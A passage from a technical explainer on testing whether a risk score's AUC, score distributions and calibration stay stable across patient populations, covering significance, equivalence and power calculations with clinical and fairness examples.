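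The same researchers later found that the advantage of electrocardiograms depends on the outcome being predicted. In *A Comparison of Patient History- and EKG-based Cardiac Risk Scores*, Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2019) trained models on 48,777 electrocardiograms from emergency visits and compared their AUCs between groups of patients. Their history score was simpler this time, with 88 features such as age, blood pressure and past diagnoses. For predicting a high troponin result within 30 days, the history score had an AUC of 0.54 for Black patients and 0.60 for white patients, while the electrocardiogram scores did not have this gap. For atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, the history score did about equally well in both groups (0.67 to 0.68), but the electrocardiogram scores reached 0.71 for Black patients and only 0.62 for white patients.

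This study also came from a single hospital system, and the researchers say they would ideally have tested the models in a different one. Fewer than half of the patients had a troponin test within 180 days, and the analysis assumed that the other results were missing at random. That assumption is doubtful if doctors decide whom to test partly from the patient's history. The 2018 study has a similar limitation because it covers only patients whom a doctor chose to test. If doctors test frequent visitors more readily, the tested patients in the two groups may differ in ways that the untested patients do not.

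### Why unequal prevalence forces a choice

When prevalence differs between two populations, a score generally can't have both covariate stability and predictive stability. The prevalences in the troponin study, 0.12 and 0.21, are enough to show why. Suppose that one level of a score is twice as common among positives as among negatives. Under covariate stability, this ratio must be the same in both populations. By Bayes' rule, the outcome rates at that level are

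low-use: (2 × 0.12) / (2 × 0.12 + 0.88) = 0.21

high-use: (2 × 0.21) / (2 × 0.21 + 0.79) = 0.35.

Patients at this score level have a 21% risk in one population and a 35% risk in the other, so predictive stability fails. The high-use rate would match the low-use rate only if the ratio among high-use patients were about 1.03 instead of 2, and then covariate stability would fail.

We can do the same calculation for a whole score. In the table below, both populations now have the distribution of scores from P in the invented example, and only their prevalence differs.

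| Score | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Outcome rate, prevalence 0.12 | Outcome rate, prevalence 0.21 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20% | 50% | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| **Medium** | 30% | 30% | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| **High** | 50% | 20% | 0.254 | 0.399 | 0.145 |

Both KS distances are zero and the AUC is 0.695 in both populations, but the average difference in outcome rate over an equal mixture of the two is 0.083. Miller and colleagues found average differences of about 0.05 to 0.08. They suggest that the relationship between the features and the outcome may differ slightly between the groups, and that the electrocardiogram scores' slightly lower predictive stability may reflect differences in physiology. Those explanations may be right, but even without them, a score with nearly perfect covariate stability would show differences of about this size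 because more of the high-use patients were positive.

An analyst can check whether prevalence is the whole explanation by comparing the odds of the outcome at each score in the two populations. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by one minus its probability. If covariate stability holds, the odds at every score differ between the populations by the same factor, which is the ratio of their overall odds. Here it is (0.21/0.79) / (0.12/0.88), or about 1.95. If the factor is roughly 1.95 at every score, the analyst can correct the predictions by multiplying their odds by it. If the factor varies a lot from one score to another, something other than prevalence has changed.

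Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that only a perfect score can have both kinds of stability when prevalence differs. The proof is short. Suppose both hold, and let f(s) be the outcome rate at score s, which is the same in both populations. Averaging f(s) over everyone in a population gives its prevalence, p. Let m₁ be the average of f(s) among positives and m₀ the average among negatives. Because of covariate stability, these averages are the same in both populations too. So in each population,

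p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Subtracting this equation for Q from the one for P gives

p_P − p_Q = (p_P − p_Q) × (m₁ − m₀).

Since the prevalences differ, we can divide by p_P − p_Q, which leaves m₁ − m₀ = 1. Outcome rates lie between 0 and 1, so m₁ must be 1 and m₀ must be 0. Every positive then has a score at which everyone is positive, and every negative has a score at which everyone is negative. The proof assumes that each population contains both positives and negatives. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that the conflict can also disappear if one group never experiences one of the outcomes, but that case is rarely of practical interest.

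The theorem is about exact stability, but a real score can come fairly close to both kinds of stability if the prevalences are similar. Matsui Smola and Smola give an approximate version for a calibrated score that passes the m most informative comparisons between the populations' score distributions. The average distance between the score and the true outcome (0 or 1) is then at most 1 / (√(m + 1) × |p_P − p_Q|). That distance cannot exceed 1, so with a prevalence difference of 0.09 the limit is informative only when m is at least 123.

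### Separation and sufficiency

Fairness researchers study the same two properties, with groups such as men and women as the populations. They call covariate stability *separation* and predictive stability *sufficiency*.

Matsui Smola and Smola trace the modern debate to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. This is a failure of separation. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups, which is sufficiency. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that no imperfect score could meet both criteria, because the groups reoffended at different rates.

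Ordinary training tends to favor sufficiency. Liu and colleagues study a model's excess error, which is how much its prediction error exceeds that of the best possible model that also knows each case's group. For squared error, their measure of the average departure from sufficiency is at most four times the square root of the excess. If the excess is 0.0001, for example, the average departure is at most 0.04. They also prove that a model with a small excess must violate separation if prevalence differs between the groups and the outcome is not perfectly predictable.

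A well-fitted model trained on both populations will often have good predictive stability and poor covariate stability. The guarantee of predictive stability is weaker for small groups and requires the model to fit each group well. A model trained only on P has no such guarantee on Q, because it may fit Q badly.

Whether the scores behave the same way also depends on the kind of shift between the populations. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyze the best possible model that uses the features but not the population a case comes from. Under covariate shift, this model has predictive stability but generally not covariate stability. Under label shift, the reverse is true. Covariate stability then holds even for a bad model, because the features have the same distribution among positives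 in both populations, and likewise among negatives. Under the other kinds of shift they consider, neither property is guaranteed.

A change in case mix can produce a large KS distance even if the outcome depends on the features in the same way in Q. Similarly, a difference in prevalence alone can produce different outcome rates at the same score. Miller and colleagues present covariate instability as a sign of different behavior or physiology, and predictive instability as a sign that similar features mean something different in the two populations. Both explanations are reasonable to investigate, but we can't confirm them from these statistics without knowing more about the shift.

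### What a stable score can hide

Both statistics reduce each case to one number, so changes in the features can cancel out in that number. Suppose a score gives a patient one point for a heart diagnosis and one for a heart prescription, and 20% of patients in each population are positive.

| Entries in the record | Positives in P | Negatives in P | Positives in Q | Negatives in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
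| **Neither (score 0)** | 20% | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| **Diagnosis only (score 1)** | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Prescription only (score 1)** | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| **Both (score 2)** | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

In both populations, 60% of positives and 20% of negatives have a score of 1. Within each class, the other scores are also equally common in P and Q, so both KS distances are zero, each score has the same outcome rate in both populations, and the AUC is unchanged. But the AUC of the diagnosis alone falls from 0.775 in P to 0.575 in Q, while the AUC of the prescription rises by the same amount. This matters to individual patients because a score of 1 corresponds to a 43% risk in both populations, but the true rate for patients with only a diagnosis is 56% in P and 20% in Q.

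*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with continuous features. A model adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. In new data the features swap ranges. Each feature's contribution changes, but their sum has exactly the same distribution as before, so monitoring the predictions would not detect the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) simulates this case with 50,000 samples and confirms that comparing the contributions detects the shift while comparing the predictions does not. The swap does no harm here because the outcome is still the sum of the two features, but it would do harm if one feature had also become less reliable.

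A score can also pass because it uses too little information. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) notes that a model can give high-risk and low-risk members of a group the same middling score without violating sufficiency. In the extreme case, a model gives everyone their population's average risk. Liu and colleagues point out that such a score satisfies sufficiency, although it can't distinguish between people in the same population. An analyst should therefore check that a stable score also has a useful AUC within each population.

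In the example with the diagnosis and the prescription, the KS distance for each feature would reveal the change. Among positives, 70% have the diagnosis in P and 30% in Q, a distance of 0.40. But checking features one at a time can miss changes in how they occur together. Mougan and colleagues simulated two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 samples, they found no difference when they used KS to compare each feature separately, even though the outcome depended on the features' product.

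Adding more checks helps, but Matsui Smola and Smola show that for any finite list of comparisons between average values, two populations can pass every comparison and still differ. Even comparing the scores at every cutoff and for both outcomes establishes only that the scores are stable.

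## Is the difference larger than chance would produce?

AUCs, KS distances and outcome rates are estimated from samples, so they vary by chance even between two samples from the same population. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the AUC is the same in both populations". The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

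Three null hypotheses are relevant to stability, and each corresponds to a different question.

| Null hypothesis | Question | Common test |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal AUC** | Does the score rank cases as well in Q as in P? | z test |
| **Equal score distributions within each outcome** | Does every cutoff have the same error rates in both populations? | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test |
| **Equal outcome distribution given the features** | Do cases with the same features have the same risk in both populations? | Conditional two-sample test |

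If two populations have equal score distributions, they also have equal AUCs. But populations with the same outcome distribution given the features can still differ in both score distribution and AUC, because their case mix can differ.

### Equal AUC

With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the AUC is the share of the 90,000 positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. If the pairs were independent, an AUC of 0.80 would have a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 90,000), or 0.0013. But the pairs share cases, so one positive with an unusually low score can put hundreds of pairs in the wrong order. The real standard error is therefore about twenty times larger.

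Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that accounts for this. Let A be the AUC, n₁ the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. Let q₁ be the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and q₂ the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Then

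SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

The first term is the variance for independent pairs. The second comes from pairs that share a negative, and the third from pairs that share a positive. We can estimate q₁ and q₂ from the data, or use the approximations q₁ = A / (2 − A) and q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) traces these approximations to an assumption that the scores have exponential distributions. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 to 5, with an AUC of 0.893. Estimating q₁ and q₂ from the ratings gives a standard error of 0.032, and the approximations give almost the same value.

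Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 in P and 0.75 in Q, each measured on 100 positives and 900 negatives. For P, the three terms in the brackets are 0.16, 2.64 and 63.93, which add up to 66.73. Dividing this sum by 90,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.027. The same calculation for Q gives 0.029.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the third term, because there are few positives. Doubling the number of negatives in P would lower the standard error from 0.0272 to only 0.0269, while doubling the number of positives would lower it to 0.0196.

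To test whether two AUCs are equal, we divide their difference by its standard error:

z = (A₁ − A₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × Cov).

Cov is the covariance of the two estimates, which measures how much their chance errors vary together. If the true AUCs are equal and the samples are large, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

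The performance drop and the transfer gap require different treatment of the covariance. The performance drop compares one model on two separate samples, whose chance errors are independent, so the covariance is zero. In the example, the standard error of the difference is √(0.027² + 0.029²), or 0.040, so z is about 1.3 and the p-value is 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.03 to 0.13. The same statistic works for surveys with complicated sampling designs, for which *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) estimates the two variances by resampling.

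The transfer gap compares two models on the same cases. If the sample from Q happens to contain several hard-to-recognize positives, both AUCs will probably be too low, and much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. Suppose the AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 came from two models tested on the same 1,000 cases, and their errors had a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the difference would be 0.022, which gives a z of 2.3 and a p-value of 0.02. If we treated the two AUCs as independent, the standard error would be 0.040 and the gap would not be significant.

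*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives the usual way to estimate the covariance. Each positive gets the share of negatives that score below it, and each negative gets the share of positives that score above it. In the first example, the positives scored 0.8 and 0.4 and the negatives scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the positives get 1 and 2/3, and the negatives get ½, 1 and 1. Both lists average 5/6, which is the AUC. The variance of the AUC is the sample variance of the first list divided by the number of positives, plus that of the second divided by the number of negatives. This is 0.056/2 + 0.083/3 = 0.056, so the standard error is 0.24, and an AUC of 0.83 from five patients is very imprecise. With two models, each case gets one share per model, and the covariance of the AUCs uses the same formula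 with sample covariances in place of sample variances. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

An analyst can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. The *pROC* package does this 2,000 times by default, keeps the numbers of positives and negatives fixed, and uses the standard deviation of the recalculated differences as the standard error.

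### Why shuffling population labels can mislead

A permutation test seems to avoid these formulas. We pool the cases from P and Q, shuffle their population labels, and recalculate the difference in AUC. We repeat this a few thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Shuffling the group labels makes the two groups alike in every way, including prevalence and case mix. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, point out that the test is therefore exact only for the null hypothesis that features and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both populations. If the populations have the same AUC but differ in other ways, the test may reject far too often.

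Suppose P and Q each supply 1,000 test cases, with 500 positives in P and 50 in Q. Within each outcome, the scores have the same distribution in both populations, and the true AUC is 0.80 in both. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the difference between the two measured AUCs has a standard deviation of 0.041, mostly because Q has so few positives. Shuffling the population labels puts about 275 positives in each group, and the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of only 0.024. The test therefore treats any difference above about 0.048 as significant, but chance would produce a difference that large in real samples about 24% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In other cases, such as when a large population has a low prevalence and a small one has a high prevalence, plain shuffling finds significance too rarely.

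DiCiccio and colleagues fix the test by dividing each difference by its standard error, which statisticians call studentizing. We calculate this ratio, z, for the real data and for every shuffle, estimating the standard error from the same arrangement of the data each time. In large samples, the shuffled z values approximately follow a standard normal distribution, and so does the real z if the AUCs are equal, even when the populations differ in other ways. In the example, a difference of 0.05 has a z of only 1.2, although it is about 2.1 standard deviations of the shuffled differences and would look significant without studentizing.

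In simulations, DiCiccio and colleagues found the same problem with the false negative rate, the share of positives that a classifier misses. They drew 200 cases from each of two groups, with 80% positives in one and 20% in the other, and used a classifier that was right 90% of the time in both. Over 10,000 simulations at the 5% level, plain shuffling wrongly rejected the hypothesis of equal rates 12.2% of the time, a basic bootstrap test 10.8%, and the studentized test 4.9%. These simulations did not use the AUC, but the researchers also prove that studentizing makes the test valid for the AUC in large samples.

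### Equal score distributions

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test checks covariate stability using the KS distances among positives and among negatives. With n cases from one population and m from the other, a distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

In the earlier example of a three-level heart attack score, the KS distance was 0.20 among positives and 0.20 among negatives. With 100 positives in each population, the threshold is 0.19 and the p-value is about 0.04, which is weak evidence of a difference. With 400 negatives in each, the threshold is 0.10 and the p-value is below one in a million, which is overwhelming evidence. A z test of equal AUC would not be significant in these data, since the AUCs of 0.695 and 0.665 differ by only 0.75 standard errors.

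Miller and colleagues' troponin study had 941 and 276 positive test cases, so a KS distance among positives would need to exceed about 0.09 to be significant. For the 3,550 and 2,022 negatives, the threshold is about 0.04.

The threshold formula assumes that no two scores are tied, so it is too strict for a score with only three levels. A permutation test handles ties correctly. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest shuffling the population labels separately among the positives and among the negatives. This keeps the number of positives in each population fixed, so a difference in prevalence cannot cause a false alarm. If a fixed model's scores have the same distribution across populations within each outcome, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement, and the p-value is exact even in small samples.

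An analyst can run this permutation test with the difference in AUC instead of the KS distance, but the null hypothesis is still that the score distributions are equal, so a small p-value would not prove that the AUCs differ.

Testing positives and negatives separately gives two chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.025 in at least one of the two tests. In the example, the result for positives would no longer be significant, but the result for negatives would be enough to reject covariate stability.

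### Equal outcomes given the features

A score can pass both previous tests even when the relationship between features and outcome differs between populations. This happened in the earlier example with a diagnosis and a prescription, where patients with only the diagnosis had a 56% risk in P and a 20% risk in Q.

When there are only a few combinations of features, we can compare the outcome rates within each one. In the example, with 1,000 patients from each population, 180 patients in P and 100 in Q have only the diagnosis. The difference in risk between these two groups is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.055, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

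With many features or continuous ones, hardly any patient in P has an exact match in Q. A conditional two-sample test compares the distribution of the outcome given the features in the two populations without needing exact matches. It is closely related to testing for conditional independence, a standard problem in statistics. If the relationship between features and outcome is the same in both populations, then once we know a patient's features x, knowing the patient's hospital gives no more information about the outcome y. This means that y is independent of the population label given x.

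*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) shows how to turn any test of conditional independence into a conditional two-sample test. Most independence tests treat each case's population as random, but a study usually fixes in advance how many cases come from each population. The procedure therefore draws the two group sizes at random, slightly below the available numbers, and discards the few cases left over.

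They also prove that this kind of testing is impossible without further assumptions when the features and outcome are continuous. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time in every situation where the null hypothesis is true, it also rejects at most 5% of the time in every situation where the null is false, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

An extremely irregular relationship between patients' features and their risk can look like a difference between populations. Suppose patients aged 61.32 at hospital P have a higher risk than patients aged 61.35 at hospital Q. The hospitals may differ, or risk may change sharply with tiny changes in age in the same way at both. No finite sample can rule out the second explanation, so any test must rely on the assumption that risk changes smoothly, or that a particular kind of model can learn it.

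A simple assumption of this kind is that risk follows a logistic regression. We fit the regression to the pooled data and check whether adding the population label and its interactions with the features improves the fit by more than chance would. This test has good power if the regression is right. If P contains younger patients than Q and the true risk curve bends in a way the regression cannot fit, we may mistake the bend for a difference between the hospitals.

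The generalized covariance measure, which Lee and colleagues use as an example, allows more flexible models. One model predicts the outcome from the features, and another predicts which population a case belongs to. We subtract each prediction from the true value, multiply the two residuals for each case, and divide the average product by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true and both models are accurate enough, the average should be near zero. The test can miss changes that cancel out. In the diagnosis and prescription example, risk is higher in P for patients with only the diagnosis and higher in Q by the same amount for patients with only the prescription, so the expected average is exactly zero.

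Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, also multiply two residuals, but they check whether the product averages zero for every combination of inputs, not just overall. They use flow matching, a generative modeling technique that turns random noise into realistic data. The test works as follows with two folds of data.

1. For each case, draw a random noise value and a random time t between 0 and 1. Blend the noise with the outcome as (1 − t) × noise + t × outcome. As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves from the noise to the outcome at a velocity of outcome minus noise.
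2. On one fold of the pooled data, train two neural networks that both take the features, the time and the blend as inputs. One predicts the velocity, and the other predicts the probability that the case came from P.
3. On the other fold, subtract the predicted velocity from the true one, and the predicted probability from the true label (1 for P, 0 for Q). Multiply the two residuals.
4. Split the cases in that fold in half. In one half, find the pattern of inputs for which the products tend to be positive or negative. Then measure how well the other half follows the same pattern, and divide the average agreement by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, the result is approximately standard normal.
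5. Swap the folds and repeat, then multiply the smaller of the two p-values by two.

This works because the best possible prediction of the velocity, at every time and blend, determines the whole distribution of the outcome given the features. If two populations share that distribution, they have the same best predictions, and the velocity residual is unrelated to the population. The theory requires both networks to approach the best possible predictions as the sample grows, and the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, so a very accurate network can compensate for a less accurate one. The populations must also overlap, so that any combination of features that can occur in one can occur in the other.

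Zhu and Zhao compared their test with two others on simulated data, with 2,000 cases per population and 500 repetitions. One, from *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trains a generator on each population, uses it to produce outcomes for the other population's cases, and compares them with the real outcomes. The other, an earlier test by Hu and Lei, estimates how much more likely each case is in one population than in the other. The table gives each test's power at the 5% level, which is how often it detected a real change. The change either shifted the average outcome by 0.2 standard deviations or doubled the standard deviation.

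| Change | Features | Outcomes | Zhu and Zhao | Gao and colleagues (diffusion model) | Hu and Lei (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 5 | 1 | 64.8% | 12.0% | 45.2% |
| **Average** | 100 | 1 | 62.4% | 3.2% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | 100 | 3 | 91.2% | 9.4% | not tested |
| **Spread** | 5 | 1 | 100% | 55.4% | 6.4% |
| **Spread** | 100 | 1 | 58.4% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| **Spread** | 100 | 3 | 56.6% | 100% | not tested |

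When nothing had changed, Zhu and Zhao's test rejected between 5.2% and 6.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. In the spread simulation with 100 features, Hu and Lei's test rejected 47.4% of the time even when the spread was the same, so its 48.0% rejection rate when the spread differed doesn't show that it can detect the difference. The diffusion version of Gao and colleagues' test was clearly better in the last row of the table. Zhu and Zhao's test is a good general choice on this evidence, but all the simulated outcomes were continuous with normal noise. The test may have less power for yes-or-no outcomes, which carry less information per case.

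Zhu and Zhao also applied the test to a trial of HIV drugs. They compared 532 people who took zidovudine alone with 522 who took zidovudine and didanosine. The outcomes were counts of two kinds of immune cell about 20 weeks later, and the features were age, weight and the counts before treatment. The two folds gave p-values of 0.0011 and 0.012, so the combined p-value was 0.002, which is strong evidence that the later counts depended on the treatment.

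A difference in prevalence alone can change the risk at the same feature values, as in the earlier spam example. Rejecting this null hypothesis therefore does not show that the AUC has fallen or that the meaning of the features has changed.

### How many cases does it take?

The power of a test depends on the size of the true difference and the number of cases. Borchers studied power for ABROCA, a fairness measure common in education research. ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, counting every gap as positive. It is at least as large as the difference in AUC, and larger if the curves cross. It can detect that a score works better for one group at strict cutoffs and for the other at lenient ones. But like the AUC, it depends only on the order of scores within each group, so it can miss a failure of covariate stability.

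Because ABROCA cannot be negative, chance pushes it above zero even when the true curves are the same. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025) simulated two groups with identical ROC curves and an AUC of 0.80. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An ABROCA of 0.08 that could indicate serious bias in a large study could therefore be due to chance alone in a small one.

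*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a permutation test for the difference in AUC between two groups. With 500 test cases from each group, the test reached the usual target of 80% power only if the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For differences of 0.05 or less, power was still well below 80% with 2,000 cases in total. When 90% of the cases came from one group or had the same outcome, power was low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1. The test shuffles group labels across all cases, so its null hypothesis is that the groups are identical, and a difference in prevalence can affect the result.

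The z test of equal AUC has similar limits. Its approximate power with 500 cases from each population, calculated using Hanley and McNeil's formula, is as follows.

| Share of positives | True AUCs 0.80 and 0.75 | True AUCs 0.80 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 40% | 91% |
| **10%** | 14% | 41% |

With 10% positives, detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power would take about 5,000 cases from each population. Even measuring a single AUC well takes more data than many studies have. *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) recommends a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. It criticizes the common rule of thumb of at least 100 positives and 100 negatives, which gives an interval about 0.12 wide for an AUC of 0.80.

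### Showing that a difference is small

With power this low, a non-significant difference is poor evidence of stability. A study with 10% positives and 500 cases per population would miss a true AUC difference of 0.05 six times out of seven. If a non-significant result were enough to establish stability, researchers could establish it more easily by collecting less data. Borchers notes that earlier education studies that reported fair models typically did not consider power.

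In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is large enough to matter, rather than zero. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the true difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range from minus the margin to plus the margin. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that range.

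For AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75, with 100 positives and 900 negatives each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.12. With a margin of 0.05, this study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If a study with ten times as many cases finds AUCs of 0.80 and 0.79, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, which shows equivalence. A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. For example, an observed gap of 0.025 with a standard error of 0.01 has a z of 2.5 and a 90% interval from 0.009 to 0.041.

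In the dropout study by Gardner and colleagues, the ensemble of imported models had no significant transfer gap at any of four universities. But with a margin of 0.05, only university A passes an equivalence test, and barely, since its interval runs from −0.004 to 0.048. At D the estimated gap is almost zero, but its interval reaches 0.11 in the local model's favor.

Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true AUC is 0.80 in both populations and 10% of cases are positive, the test needs about 500 positives from each population to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05. An analyst who only cares about losses can use a one-sided version, which requires the upper end of the interval to be below the margin and places no limit on how much better the model does in Q. The analyst should choose the margin before seeing the interval, because otherwise the test has no value, and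 should base it on how much harm the loss would do. Losing 0.05 of AUC may be acceptable in a tool used to sort routine appointments but unacceptable in one used to decide who gets a heart scan.

### Many comparisons and many training runs

A table with four populations has 12 off-diagonal entries. If nothing has really changed and we test each entry at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%, assuming the tests are independent. The problem is worse when we test features one at a time, because there are often many more of them. With 272 laboratory tests, the number Agniel and colleagues examined, we would expect about 14 false alarms.

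The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 12 entries would need a p-value below 0.0042. Zhu and Zhao use it to combine their folds because it remains valid when tests depend on each other, as they also do when several models share test cases. However, it reduces power. An analyst who wants to cover every possible mixture of groups can also use bounds that hold for all of them at once.

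An analyst can claim that a model is stable in *every* population without correcting for multiple comparisons, provided the model passes an equivalence test at the 5% level in each one. The claim would be wrong only if an unstable population passed its test by mistake. With small test sets, however, even a perfectly stable model will rarely pass all 12 tests.

These tests also treat the models as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's method accounts for the chance selection of test cases, but assumes that training is finished and that the training data are independent of the test data. Treating the model as fixed is right for a hospital deciding whether to use one particular model. But a researcher who wants to know whether models trained in P generally do worse in Q also has to account for differences between training runs.

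Suppose the transfer gap has a standard error of 0.025 from the test cases and a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs. With one run, the total standard error is √(0.025² + 0.020²), or 0.032. Averaging five runs lowers it to 0.027, but adding more runs can't bring it below 0.025 because every run uses the same test cases. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, which makes the confidence interval wider. In the glaucoma study by Rahman and colleagues, the drop of 0.211 had a standard error of about 0.017 over three seeds, and the 95% interval had to extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96.

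Researchers often use cross-validation to see how a model would vary with a different sample of training cases, which changing the seed does not show. They split the data into folds and test a model on each fold after training it on the others. The results are not independent, because the training sets overlap and every test case is also used to train the models for other folds. To measure the effect of this, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same fraction of the labels at random in each, so that models trained on the two copies had the same expected performance. On one dataset, DeLong's test at the 5% level found a significant difference 21% of the time after ordinary 10-fold cross-validation. After 30 repetitions of the cross-validation, this rose to 77%, because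 the test treated each repetition as new evidence.

Of 210 published biomedical studies that compared models across folds and described their test clearly enough to check, 204 ignored this dependence. Zeng and colleagues propose a test that repeatedly splits the data in half to produce pairs of independent results, then uses those pairs to estimate the dependence directly. For a train-by-test table, it is simpler to set aside one test sample from each population before training and use it to test every model in that population's column.

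## Does a lower AUC mean that the learned relationship has changed?

Suppose a model's AUC is lower in Q than in P by more than chance would explain. One explanation is that the outcome depends on the features differently in Q, so the model has learned the wrong relationship for these cases. Another is that the relationship is the same but the cases in Q are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. If the relationship has changed, collecting outcomes in Q and retraining may help. If the cases are just more alike, a new model with the same features would do no better. We can't tell from the AUC alone which explanation is right, and the AUC can also stay the same when the relationship has changed.

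### Why similar cases are harder to rank

Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on age, in the same way at two hospitals, and a model uses age as its score.

| Age | Risk at both hospitals | Patients in P | Patients in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 10% | 400 | 200 |
| **65** | 30% | 200 | 600 |
| **80** | 50% | 400 | 200 |

Each hospital has 300 positives and 700 negatives, but the AUC is 0.729 in P and 0.652 in Q. In P, 34% of the positive-negative pairs consist of a positive aged 80 and a negative aged 50, which the model ranks correctly. In Q, only 9% do. Another 36% of the pairs in Q consist of two 65-year-olds, who get the same score. The model is just as correct in Q as in P, and no model that uses only age could have a higher AUC in Q.

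If every predicted risk r is correct, the AUC depends only on how the risks are distributed. For any two cases i and j, the probability that i is positive and j is negative is rᵢ(1 − rⱼ). The expected AUC is therefore approximately

AUC = Σ rᵢ(1 − rⱼ) × [1 if rᵢ > rⱼ; ½ if rᵢ = rⱼ; 0 otherwise] / Σ rᵢ(1 − rⱼ),

where both sums run over all ordered pairs of cases. If everyone has the same risk, every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5, however accurate that risk is. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) therefore suggests reading the AUC as a measure of how widely risk is dispersed in a population.

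The same paper shows that the AUC of a risk model depends strongly on the population's average risk. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about prevalence, which applies when the distribution of features within each outcome is fixed. Here the risk at each set of feature values is fixed instead, so the average risk can change only if the distribution of features changes.

Real studies also show the effect of case mix, though less clearly. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe a heart disease model whose AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. They also examined QRISK2, a British score for cardiovascular risk, in 364 general practices. Its average AUC was 0.83, but they estimated that the AUC in a new practice could be from 0.76 to 0.88.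 The AUC was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers, which Riley and colleagues note may be because these patients are more alike or because the predictors have weaker effects among them.

A review of similar heart risk models, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (2019), found that the AUC tended to rise with the spread of age and total cholesterol but fall with the spread of HDL cholesterol. Studies with more varied participants had the highest AUCs among women, but there was no such trend among men. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of case mix because the studies also differ in many other ways.

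### How a weaker effect can leave the AUC unchanged

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, ran simulations with a single normally distributed feature and a logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, then adds the products and a constant to get the linear predictor. A higher linear predictor means a higher risk.

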